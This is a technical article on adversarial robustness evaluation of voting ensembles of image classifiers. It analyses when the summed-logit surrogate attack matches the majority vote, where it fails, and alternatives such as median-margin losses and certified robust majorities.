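# The summed-logit attack on voting ensembles: how it approximates the vote and where it fails

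## The majority vote and the summed-logit attack

An ensemble is a group of classifiers that answer the same question together. In the simplest form, each classifier, or *member*, votes for one class, and the ensemble's answer is the class that most members choose. Researchers have proposed this majority vote as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, because the attacker has to mislead several members with the same alteration. The vote is hard to test because the strongest attacks on neural networks follow a gradient, and a vote count has no useful gradient. Attackers therefore add up the members' raw scores (logits), attack that smooth total, and check whether the altered input also changes the vote. This is usually called the *logits-summed attack*. If the total approximates the vote poorly, the attack can fail even when another alteration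 would change the vote, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Let $x$ be an image with true class $y$ that a classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example is an image $x'$, close to $x$, that the same classifier gets wrong. How close it must be is set by convention. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. This lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The images within the limit form a box around $x$, written $B(x)$.

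*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences under the *white-box* threat model, in which the attacker has the architecture, the weights and any other information the attack needs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes one exception for defences that use randomness, where the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not their outcomes.

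A network's last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the *logits* $z_1, \dots, z_C$, and the highest decides the class. The *softmax* turns them into probabilities, and the *cross-entropy* loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the true class:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad L(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

The attacker tries to make $L$ large. Its gradient with respect to the image is

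$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,\nabla_x z_c,$$

so a step along it tends to lower the true class's logit and raise the others, with most weight on the likeliest rival. If the network is so confident that $p_y$ rounds to 1, all the weights in this formula round to 0 and the attacker has nothing to go on. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 model whose gradient was zero in almost every entry. They divided its logits by a constant, which changes no decision, and the same attack then succeeded far more often.

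The standard attack is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD, which despite its name climbs the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x)}\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

The attacker starts at a random point in the box, checks whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss, and moves every value by the same small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. If the result is outside the box, the projection $\Pi$ brings it back, which for an L-infinity limit means clipping each value to its allowed range. The attacker then repeats the process from the new point. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used steps of size 2 within the limit of 8, taking seven steps during training and twenty in their hardest test.

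PGD is also the engine of *adversarial training*. At each training step the trainer attacks the current network and then adjusts its weights $\theta$ so that it classifies the attacked images correctly. This approximates the problem

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026) correctly classify 82 to 94% of unaltered images, and 27 to 64% under attack at 8/255.

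That second range is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack. Any measured value is only an upper bound, because a classifier is robust at $x$ only if it is right everywhere in the box, and an attack tests perhaps a few hundred points there and can miss the ones the classifier gets wrong. The measured value also depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. With the same weights, one CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues got 87.3% of clean images right, 56.1% after a single large gradient step, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty.

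Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would no longer choose the amount of effort themselves. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as lost if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, a PGD with momentum that halves its own step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits cannot affect.
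- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's scores but no gradient.

On 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and lower by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. Adversarial training held up comparatively well. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' defence on CIFAR-10 fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack is still widely used, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it to measure robustness. But three of its four attacks need gradients and the fourth, Square Attack, needs graded scores, so AutoAttack is of little use against a vote that outputs only a class label.

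### Four ways to combine members

Suppose the ensemble has $n$ members. Let $z_{i,c}(x)$ be the logit that member $i$ gives class $c$, let $p_{i,c}(x)$ be the matching softmax probability, and let $F_i(x) = \arg\max_c z_{i,c}(x)$ be the class that member $i$ predicts.

| Rule | Answer on input $x$ |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | $\arg\max_c \sum_i \mathbf{1}[F_i(x) = c]$ |
| Summed logits | $\arg\max_c \sum_i z_{i,c}(x)$ |
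| Averaged probabilities | $\arg\max_c \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_{i,c}(x)$ |
| Random draw | $F_i(x)$ for one member $i$ picked at random |

Dividing the summed logits by $n$ changes no decision, so researchers use the terms "summed logits" and "averaged logits" interchangeably. A random draw of a member can give different answers for the same image, so researchers score it by its expected accuracy. If every member is equally likely to be drawn, this is the share of members that are right, averaged over the test images. The vote needs a rule for ties, and *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) breaks them arbitrarily. With three members and ten classes, a tie can easily happen, since it only requires one member to be right and the other two to choose different wrong classes.

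The rules can disagree on the same input. A member's *margin* is its logit for the true class minus its highest other logit, so a member with a negative margin is wrong. With two classes and three members whose margins are 2, 2 and −5, the vote is right by two to one, but the margins add up to −1, so the summed logits are wrong. The members give the true class probabilities of about 0.88, 0.88 and 0.01, which average 0.59, so the averaged probabilities are right. A randomly drawn member is right two times in three. The summed logits fail here because logits are unbounded, so the third member can outweigh the other two, whereas no member can add more than 1 to a sum of probabilities.

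Three of these rules are settings of a single dial. Divide every logit by a number $T$, the *temperature*, before the softmax, and then average the probabilities. As $T$ approaches 0, each member's probabilities approach 1 for the class it names and 0 for the rest, and the average becomes the vote. When $T$ is very large,

$$p_{i,c} \approx \frac{1}{C}\Big(1 + \frac{z_{i,c} - \bar z_i}{T}\Big),$$

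where $\bar z_i$ is the mean of member $i$'s logits. That mean is the same for every class, so the class with the highest average probability is now the class with the highest summed logit. At a low but non-zero temperature the average is a softened vote, and unlike the vote itself it has a gradient. The difficulty there is the rounding to zero described above, which gets worse as $T$ falls. Even at the ordinary temperature $T = 1$ it was a worry for *Strength in Numbers* (2018), whose ensemble averages probabilities and whose evaluation therefore includes extra attacks on the raw logits.

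### Why the vote has no useful gradient

An example ensemble has three members, A, B and C, and two classes, cat (the true class) and dog. An attacker moves the image a distance $t$ in one fixed direction, and we assume for simplicity that every margin falls by exactly $t$.

| $t$ | Margin of A | Margin of B | Margin of C | Votes for cat | Sum of margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
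| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1.6 | 1.4 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 1 | −0.3 |

The number of votes for cat drops from 3 to 2 at $t = 0.5$, from 2 to 1 at $t = 1$, where the ensemble's answer changes to dog, and from 1 to 0 at $t = 3$. The slope of the count is undefined at these drops and zero everywhere else, so an attacker at $t = 0.6$ who looks only at the votes cannot tell whether increasing or decreasing $t$ would help. But the sum of the margins falls steadily, by 3 per unit of $t$.

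The same argument applies to real images, which have thousands of colour values. Logits vary continuously with the image, so unless some member's two highest logits are exactly tied, a small enough change to the image changes no votes, and the gradient of the vote count is zero. Exact ties lie on the thin surfaces between regions, where the count can jump. PGD on the vote itself would take the sign of this zero gradient, which is also zero, so it would never move from its random starting point. The resulting "robust accuracy" would be accuracy on images with a little random noise.

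This is *gradient masking*, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. Athalye and colleagues call the gradients *shattered* when a non-differentiable operation causes the masking, as it does here.

### The attack, step by step

The *summed-logit surrogate* is the differentiable classifier whose logits are $s_c(x) = \sum_i z_{i,c}(x)$. The attack uses gradient ascent to increase the surrogate's loss, but its success is measured on the majority vote.

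1. Pick a random starting point $x_0$ in the box $B(x)$.
2. Run all $n$ members on the current image $x_t$ and add their logits, class by class, to get $s(x_t)$.
3. Compute the cross-entropy of the sum, $L = -s_y + \log\sum_c e^{s_c}$.
4. Take the gradient of $L$ with respect to the image and move to $x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
5. Project: clip each colour value to within 8/255 of its original, and to the range from 0 to 1.
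6. Run the real majority vote on the new image. If the vote is wrong, save the image and count $x$ as broken.
7. Otherwise go back to step 2. When the steps run out, restart from a new random point if the budget allows.

The robust accuracy is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly both when clean and at every step of every restart. Other attacks can replace PGD; Devvrit and colleagues also ran FAB and a reduced AutoAttack on the summed logits.

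With $q = \mathrm{softmax}(s)$, the gradient in step 4 works out as

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(q_c - \mathbf{1}[c=y]\big)\,\nabla_x z_{i,c}(x).$$

The weights in the bracket depend on the class but not on the member, so a member that is already wrong gets the same weights as one that is still right. Adding the logits also makes them $n$ times as large as averaging would, which brings the softmax closer to the point where its gradient rounds to zero. Evaluators can avoid this without any downside by dividing the sum by $n$.

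Step 6 is easy to get wrong, because code that attacks the surrogate most naturally tests the surrogate too. At $t = 1.2$ in the table, the vote has already gone to dog, but the margins still add up to 0.9, so an evaluator who tests the sum misses a success and reports too high a robust accuracy. With margins of 2, 2 and −5, the sum is wrong but the vote is right, so the same evaluator records a false success. Devvrit and colleagues encountered this second error with trained networks, when one weak member pushed the sum to the wrong class on images that the other two still got right. Because both errors can occur, robust accuracy measured on the surrogate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the vote's. If the evaluator tests the vote, every success is a real adversarial example, and the reported robust accuracy can only be too high, as with any attack.

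The two sets of margins also show that the loss is not *consistent*, the term Tramèr and colleagues use for a loss whose higher values always mean a stronger attack. The image with margins 2, 2 and −5 has a higher loss on the sum than the image at $t = 1.2$, but only the image at $t = 1.2$ breaks the vote. PGD may pass through an image that breaks the vote and then leave it for one with a higher loss that does not, which is the reason to test the vote at every step and not just the last. If the ensemble settles ties by a fresh random draw at each test and the evaluator keeps the first failure, an unlucky draw will sooner or later count as a successful attack, so it is better to fix the tie rule beforehand.

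### Two general tools for missing gradients

In Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), introduced by Athalye and colleagues in 2018, the attacker runs the defence unchanged on the forward pass and replaces its non-differentiable part with a smooth function only when computing the gradient. The method allows any differentiable function that approximates the missing part. Devvrit and colleagues read it too narrowly when they set it aside for votes because they take it to cover only operations close to the identity, whose output nearly equals their input. The identity is a special case in the 2018 paper. Against a defence that encodes each pixel as a string of zeros and ones, the paper used a clipped ramp as the approximation and reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031. BPDA could therefore use the summed logits to approximate the vote. The summed-logit attack also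 uses the sum on the forward pass, except when testing for success. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing a component on both passes was much less effective than BPDA against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is a method for attacking defences that use randomness. The gradient of one random run may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many runs, which works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated a network that switches off neurons at random with ten runs per step. If the defence picks a random member of a small ensemble, the attacker can average over all $n$ members exactly instead of sampling. Averaging their losses gives *expected-loss PGD*. Averaging their logits before taking the loss gives *expected-logit PGD*, which is the summed-logit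 attack with the sum divided by $n$ if every member is equally likely to be picked.

### Where the name comes from

Devvrit and colleagues coined the term "logits-summed attack" in 2020 for what they called "the only method used in the literature" against voting ensembles. They cited two precedents, but neither quite fits. Tramèr and colleagues attacked EMPIR, a vote among three networks of different numerical precision, by averaging the members' probabilities, not their logits. Devvrit and colleagues also cited the 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues as mentioning the method, but it doesn't discuss voting ensembles or summed logits. The closest material in it is the general form of BPDA and a passing remark that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

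The summed-logit attack is older than its name. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) attacks a weighted sum of several models' logits under the label "ensemble in logits". Its aim is to fool a model the attacker cannot see, since an image that fools several known models at once is more likely to fool an unknown one. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) still adds logits for that purpose. Against a voting ensemble, the attacker can see every member, so the sum only has to approximate the vote count.

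*Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences for text classifiers, adopts the terms "logits-summed" and "majority-vote" and finds that voting gives better robustness figures. But it recommends the logit rule to anyone who needs to prove that a defence works, because the literature lacks effective attacks on voting, which may make comparisons between voting defences and others unfair.

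## Theory: when the summed logits and the vote agree

The summed-logit attack is most reliable when the class with the highest summed logit is also the class with the most votes. If all members predict the same class for an image, that class always has the highest summed logit too. If the members are split, whether the two classes match depends on the sizes of the members' logit margins, which don't affect the vote.

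### Conditions for agreement

Suppose every member predicts class $j$. Then $z_{i,j} > z_{i,c}$ for every member $i$ and every other class $c$. Adding the $n$ inequalities for each $c$ gives $s_j > s_c$, so the summed logits are also largest at $j$. This holds for any number of members and classes, whether or not $j$ is the correct class.

The members do have to name the same class, and being wrong together is not enough. Take three members and four classes. Each member gives the true class a logit of 2, gives one wrong class a 3 and gives the other two classes 0, and each picks a different wrong class for its 3. Every member is wrong, so the vote is wrong however the ensemble breaks ties. But the summed logits are 6 for the true class and 3 for each of the others, so the sum is right. In general, with $m_i$ for the margin of member $i$,

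$$s_y - \max_{c\neq y} s_c \;\ge\; \sum_i m_i,$$

because the best total that a single wrong class can reach is at most the total of every member's favourite wrong class. With two classes there is only one wrong class and the two sides are equal.

So with two classes the sum is right when the margins add up to more than zero, and the vote is right when more than half of them are positive. Let $n$ be odd, which rules out ties, and let $k$ members be on the winning side of the vote. Write $m_{\min}$ and $m_{\max}$ for the smallest and largest absolute margin in the ensemble. The winning side contributes at least $k\,m_{\min}$ to the sum, and the losing side takes away at most $(n-k)\,m_{\max}$. The rules must agree if the first number is larger, which for a split vote means

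$$\frac{m_{\max}}{m_{\min}} < \frac{k}{n-k}.$$

The closest possible vote has $k = (n+1)/2$, so agreement is certain, whatever the split, when

$$\frac{m_{\max}}{m_{\min}} < \frac{n+1}{n-1}.$$

When the majority is one vote, the limit on this ratio is 2 for three members, 1.5 for five and 1.25 for nine. It tightens because a one-vote lead is proportionally smaller in a larger ensemble, so a smaller difference in average margin size can outweigh it. The limit is much higher for a lopsided vote, reaching 3.5 at seven to two. The condition on this ratio cannot be weakened, since three members with margins of 1, 1 and −2 are at the limit of 2 and their sum is exactly zero.

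The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The sum and the vote disagree exactly when the losing side's absolute margins add up to more than the winning side's.

The guarantee fails at the vote's boundary, which is where an attacker would want it. The vote can only change where some member's margin passes through zero, and $m_{\min}$ is zero there, so no limit on the ratio can hold. With three members, a typical point on the boundary has one margin at zero, one positive and one negative, and the sum is zero there only if the last two cancel. In the cat-and-dog example above, the vote changes at $t = 1$, where the margins are 2, 0 and −0.5, but the sum does not change sign until $t = 1.5$.

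### The two errors

Both of the surrogate's errors can occur with three members. Margins of +1, +1 and −5 sum to −3, a false success because the vote still holds. Margins of −0.5, −0.5 and +4 sum to +3, a missed success because the vote has already changed.

Testing the vote at every step catches the missed success, but the false success can still mislead the search. Starting from margins of +1, +1 and −5, the attacker can lower the sum by 3 by pushing the third member from −5 to −8, which changes no votes, or by pushing each of the other two from +1 to −0.5, which makes the majority wrong. Both give the same sum. One reason to expect this error in practice, given by Devvrit and colleagues, is that networks often assign a wrong class to an adversarial example with high confidence, so a single fooled member can have a very large negative margin.

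### The scale of the logits

Multiplying all of one member's logits by a positive constant doesn't change its vote, because its highest logit stays the highest, but it can change which class has the highest summed logit. For example, margins of +1, +1 and −1 add up to +1, which agrees with the vote. Tripling the third member's logits makes the margins add up to −1, which disagrees with the vote. With two classes, whenever the vote is split, multiplying the logits of any member on the losing side by a large enough constant will make the sum disagree with the vote.

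This matters because networks do produce logits on different scales. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) compared the spread of logits across networks on 1,000 images. For targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong class, it found that dividing the logits by 5 suited ResNet-50 and dividing by 10 suited DenseNet-121, while a third network did better with a different correction. As a general remedy, the paper standardises each network's logits on each image by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation and a temperature.

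An evaluator could also standardise the logits of each member of a voting ensemble, since standardising never changes a vote. With two classes, however, this removes all the graded information. The mean lies halfway between the two logits and the standard deviation is half the distance between them, so every member's standardised logits are exactly +1 and −1 before the temperature is applied. Their sum is the vote count again, with the same flat steps. With more classes, some graded information remains. The logit sizes that make the sum disagree with the vote also make it useful to an attacker, so no rescaling can remove the problem entirely.

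A defender can also easily distort the test, deliberately or not, by changing the scale of one member's logits. If the defender multiplies them by 1,000, the vote stays the same on every image, and so does its true robust accuracy. But the class with the largest summed logit is now almost always that member's top class, so the summed-logit attack becomes an attack on a single member. The measured robust accuracy could then rise a lot. Evaluators should at least check that the members' margins are of similar size before adding their logits.

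Some designers combine logits to preserve their relative magnitudes. *E-SMAD* (2026), a defence made of several student networks, averages their logits instead of taking a vote for this reason. *HEDGE* (2026), a detector of AI-generated images, also averages logits, because the softmax squeezes large logit differences into probabilities near 0 or 1, which can hide disagreement between its members. Both systems base their decisions on the averaged logits, so an attacker can differentiate them directly and needs no surrogate.

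### Summed losses and averaged probabilities

An attacker can also approximate the vote smoothly by adding the members' losses, as expected-loss PGD does, or by averaging their probabilities. These two methods and the summed logits can rank the same pair of images differently. Suppose there are two classes and three members. On image A, the members give the true class probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9, so the majority still votes for it. On image B, they give it 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, so the majority votes for the wrong class. A good approximation would therefore rank B as the better attack.

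| Stand-in | Case A (vote holds) | Case B (vote falls) | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed loss, to be raised | 7.12 | 1.94 | A |
| Summed margins, to be lowered | −2.51 | +1.39 | A |
| Loss of the averaged probability, to be raised | 0.51 | 0.57 | B |

With two classes, a member's margin is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.20 for a probability of 0.9, −0.41 for 0.4 and −6.91 for 0.001. The confident mistake in case A adds 6.91 to the summed loss, while the two narrow mistakes in case B add only 1.83 in total. Averaging the probabilities limits the effect of a confident mistake, because no member can lower the average by more than a third. But the averaged probability in case B is 0.57, so an evaluator who tested the average instead of the vote would record the attack as a failure.

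Averaged probabilities can also rank images wrongly. If the members give the true class 0.51, 0.51 and 0.01, the majority still votes for it, but the average is only 0.34. An attacker who lowers the average would choose this image over case B. The cap makes such errors smaller but does not rule them out.

### Why summed losses suit targeted attacks

The function $-\log$ is convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

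$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i -\log p_i .$$

The left side is the loss of the averaged probability, and the right side is the averaged loss. They are 0.51 and 2.37 in case A, and 0.57 and 0.65 in case B.

In an untargeted attack, $p_i$ is the probability of the true class and the attacker wants to increase the loss. The averaged loss is an upper bound, so raising it does not necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. In case A, one member accounts for nearly all of the right side of the inequality, and the left side has barely changed.

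In a targeted attack, $p_i$ is the probability of the class the attacker wants, and the attacker tries to lower the loss. Lowering the upper bound forces the left side down. If $n$ is odd, the target class is also guaranteed to win the vote once the summed target loss is below $\frac{n+1}{2}\log 2$, which is 1.39 for three members. This is because, if the target class does not have a majority, at least $(n+1)/2$ members give it a probability of at most one half, and each of them contributes at least $\log 2$ to the summed loss. The true-class loss has no such threshold in an untargeted attack, because one member's loss can grow without limit while the others still classify the input correctly.

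With two classes, the attacker can switch from the untargeted form to the targeted one, since "anything but cat" means "dog". The summed loss on the wrong class is 4.61 in case A and 3.32 in case B, so an attacker who minimises it correctly chooses B. Maximising the summed loss on the true class ranks the two cases incorrectly, even though the logits and loss function are the same. The targeted form can fail when one member gives the wrong class a very low probability. If two members give the wrong class a probability of 0.6 and the third gives it 0.0001, the wrong class wins the vote, but the summed target loss is 10.23. If all three give it 0.45, the loss is only 2.40, though the true class still wins.

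*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a team, FatFingers, that used this inequality in the 2017 contest at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, and came third in the targeted track. The team minimised the averaged loss instead of the loss of the averaged probability, which generally hit the target more often for a given number of steps. It also chose the averaged loss because a sum of logarithms keeps the networks separate and is easier to optimise than the logarithm of an average, which ties them together in one expression. *ARMOR++* (2026) attacks deepfake detectors that have two classes, and its target is "real", so it computes its gradients from the averaged loss, then scores the candidate images by averaged probability.

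For training, *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) replaces the error of a two-class majority vote with the average error of the voters. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the voting weight is on the wrong class, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the average error. A defender who lowers the average error therefore lowers an upper bound on the vote's error. An attacker who raises the average error may not raise the vote's error at all. For example, if exactly one of three equally weighted voters is wrong on every image, the average error is 33% and the vote makes no mistakes.

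### What transfer attacks found

Researchers have compared the three stand-ins mostly in transfer attacks, which target unseen networks. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about votes, because fooling one unknown network is a different task from fooling a majority of known ones.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* attacked three image classifiers together and tested the resulting images on a fourth, held-out classifier. When Inception v3 was held out, the paper's momentum attack fooled it on 87.9% of images with combined logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. The order was the same when each of the other three networks was held out. The differences were smaller on the attacked networks, and when ResNet-152 was held out, averaged probabilities fooled them slightly more often, at 99.8% against 99.6%.

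The same team won both attack tracks of the 2017 contest with combined logits. The runner-up in the untargeted track averaged losses and scored 0.777 to the winner's 0.782. The two entries used different networks and only the winner's used momentum, so the gap is weak evidence that logits work better than losses. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) ran targeted attacks with 20 networks on 100 images and found that weighted losses did at least as well as weighted logits or probabilities. The inequality above would explain why losses do well in targeted attacks, though this test and the one by FatFingers are limited evidence that they do.

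Combined logits became the default anyway. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) used them for every attack it compared. More recent work addresses other questions. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, attributes high success rates to methods that adjust each network's weight during the attack. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) compares whole attacks and finds that existing ones do not generalise to harder scenarios.

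### The median margin

For two classes and an odd number of members there is a loss that always matches the vote. The vote is right when at least $(n+1)/2$ of the margins are positive, and this happens exactly when the middle one is positive. So take

$$L_{\text{med}} = -\,\mathrm{median}(m_1, \dots, m_n).$$

The loss, which is the negated median margin, is positive on every image that breaks the vote and negative on every image that doesn't, leaving aside exact ties. Any image that breaks the vote therefore has a higher loss than any image that doesn't, which makes the loss consistent. The loss is −2.20 in case A and +0.41 in case B. It is −1 for margins of +1, +1 and −5, and +0.5 for margins of −0.5, −0.5 and +4, so it avoids both errors. In the cat-and-dog example, the median is member B's margin, $1 - t$, which reaches zero at $t = 1$, just as the vote changes. Multiplying one member's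 logits by a positive constant can change the size of the median but not its sign.

With an even number of members, the vote can tie, so the loss depends on the tie rule. If a tie counts as a failure of the defence, the true class needs $n/2 + 1$ votes, and the attacker should use the margin ranked $n/2 + 1$ from the top. If the true class wins ties, it needs only $n/2$ votes, and the attacker should use the margin ranked $n/2$.

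A consistent loss ranks images correctly but may still be hard for a gradient attack to maximize. The difficulty depends on how the members' gradients combine, since they sometimes cancel.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, a class can win without a majority. Suppose two of five members name the true class and the other three name three different wrong classes. The true class wins with two votes against one for each wrong class, but three of the five margins are negative, and so is the median. A negative median therefore no longer proves that the vote is wrong, though a positive one still proves that it is right, because a majority always wins. Ensembles of three are an exception if ties count as failures. A lone correct member can then at best tie, so the sign of the median margin shows whether the vote is right for any number of classes.

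The idea extends to any ensemble. Suppose we add the same number $\tau$ to every member's logit for the true class. As $\tau$ increases, members switch to the true class one at a time, in order of their margins, and none switches away. The loss is the value of $\tau$ at which the true class starts to win the vote under the ensemble's own tie rule. It is positive when the vote is wrong and negative when it is right, and for two classes and odd $n$ it equals $L_{\text{med}}$. In the five-member example, suppose the margins are +2, +1, −0.5, −1 and −3, and the second member's next choice is a class that already has a vote. The true class keeps winning until its logits have dropped by 1, when the second member switches and gives a rival class two votes. The loss is therefore −1, which correctly shows that the vote is right, whereas the median formula gives +0.5, which wrongly shows an error.

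An attacker also has to consider where the lost votes go. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that moving a member from the winning class to the attacker's chosen class narrows the gap between them by two votes, while moving it to a third class narrows the gap by only one. If three members all start out correct, an attacker who moves two of them to the same wrong class wins by two to one. An attacker who moves them to different wrong classes gets a three-way tie, and the tie rule decides. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives ties to the class that comes first in the list of labels. Under that rule, the correct class would win the three-way tie only if it came before both wrong classes on the list.

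### The robust-majority guarantee

The vote has a guarantee over the whole box $B(x)$ that the sum lacks. If more than half of the members each classify every image in the box correctly, the vote is also correct throughout the box, because those members always form a majority for the true class. This holds however wrong or confident the remaining members are.

Mangal and colleagues turned this into a certificate, a check that can prove an ensemble's answer constant throughout the box. Each member has its own certificate, which may fail to cover a given image. In the worst case, every uncertified member votes for the same rival. So the ensemble's answer cannot change within the box if the certified votes for it outnumber the uncertified votes plus the certified votes for any one rival. Two certified votes out of three are enough. So are three out of seven, if one member is uncertified and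 the other three are certified for three different rivals.

The paper gives an example of how much this can help. Suppose three members are each certified and correct on 50 of 100 images. If 75 images have exactly two such members each, the vote is certified and correct on all 75. This is the maximum, since it uses all 150 certificates. But if 25 images have all three members and the other 75 have one each, the vote is certified on only 25. Three members with a robust accuracy of 50% can thus give a vote with a guarantee on anything from 25% to 75% of the images. Mangal and colleagues found that the right balance between difference and overlap among members is difficult to achieve on realistic data.

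The guarantee does not extend to every way of combining certified members. A *cascade* runs its members in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one whose certificate succeeds. At a nearby image, an earlier member may be certified for a different class, and the cascade then returns that class instead. One cascade for handwritten digits was correct and reported as certified on 96.33% of the test images, but the attack that Mangal and colleagues designed left it correct on 11.17%.

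This argument also differs from the better-known case for voting, Condorcet's jury theorem. Under that theorem, a majority becomes more accurate as it grows if its members are each right more than half of the time and make their mistakes independently. For example, the majority vote of three such members who are each right 60% of the time is right 64.8% of the time. An attacker who looks for one image that fools several members at once is trying to destroy that independence. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction for committees of language models that grade other models' answers. Attacks succeeded 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven, compared with 73.8% against its most vulnerable model alone, but Maloyan notes that the jury theorem does not by itself establish robustness.

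A robust majority does not guarantee that the summed logits give the right class. Even if two of three members are right everywhere in the box, the third can outweigh them if its logits are extreme enough, however large their margins are. A guarantee for the sum has to constrain the size of the logits as well as their order. Designers who want a certificate for averaged logits therefore cannot simply reuse the members' own certificates, and instead treat the ensemble as one large network, as Mangal and colleagues describe.

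Averaged probabilities fall between summed logits and the vote. If two of three members give the true class a probability above 0.75 everywhere in the box, the average stays above one half whatever probability the third gives. By the same argument, for odd $n$ the average stays above one half if a majority of members stay above $n/(n+1)$, which is 0.9 for nine members.

The vote can have a robustness guarantee even when no single member is robust. The 2023 paper on $\ell_0$ attacks, in which the attacker may change a limited number of input features by any amount, gives each member a separate set of features, so one changed feature can affect only one member. If nine members vote seven to two, two changed features can at worst make it five to four, and the answer stays the same. If the logits were summed instead, a single changed feature could reverse the result, because a corrupted member's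 contribution would no longer be limited to one vote.

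## Theory: when the surrogate's gradient misleads

The examples so far compared finished images and checked which of them a loss ranks higher. PGD instead chooses each step using only the slope of the loss at the current image. That slope can be zero, or can lead away from every image that breaks the vote, even when such images lie within the allowed perturbation.

### How the members' gradients combine

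Let $J_i$ be member $i$'s Jacobian, the matrix whose row $c$ is the gradient $\nabla_x z_{i,c}$. Let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The class weights in the attack's gradient formula then form the vector $q - e_y$, known as the *residual*. In this notation the gradients for summed logits and for summed losses are

$$\nabla_x L\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) = \sum_i J_i^{\top}(q - e_y), \qquad \nabla_x \sum_i L(z_i) = \sum_i J_i^{\top}(p_i - e_y),$$

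where $q$ is the softmax of the summed logits and $p_i$ is the softmax of member $i$'s own logits. The members share one residual when the attacker sums their logits, and each has its own when the attacker sums their losses.

With two classes, both formulas reduce to weighted sums of margin gradients:

$$-(1-q_y)\sum_i \nabla m_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\sum_i (1-p_{i,y})\,\nabla m_i, \qquad 1-p_{i,y} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m_i}}.$$

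PGD takes the sign of the gradient, so the positive factor $1-q_y$ has no effect unless it rounds to zero. The direction of a summed-logit step therefore depends on the gradients of the margins but not on their values, and the steepest member has the most influence. Suppose three members have margins $1+t$, $1+t$ and $1-3t$ at position $t$ along some line. The total is $3-t$, so the attack increases $t$. This fools the third member once $t$ exceeds $1/3$, but it also increases the margins of the other two. Decreasing $t$ below $-1$ would have fooled both of them and changed the vote.

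Summed losses take the margins into account, but they give the most weight to members that are already fooled. A member with a margin of −5 gets a weight of 0.993, one with a margin of 0.5 gets 0.38, and one with a margin of 3 gets 0.05. An attacker who needs one more vote should concentrate on the member at 0.5, but most of each step goes into making the member at −5 more wrong. Steepness makes this worse. Multiplying the logits of a wrong member with a margin of −1 by 10 raises its influence on the gradient from 0.73 to about 10. The same change to a correct member with a margin of 1 lowers its influence from 0.27 to 0.0005.

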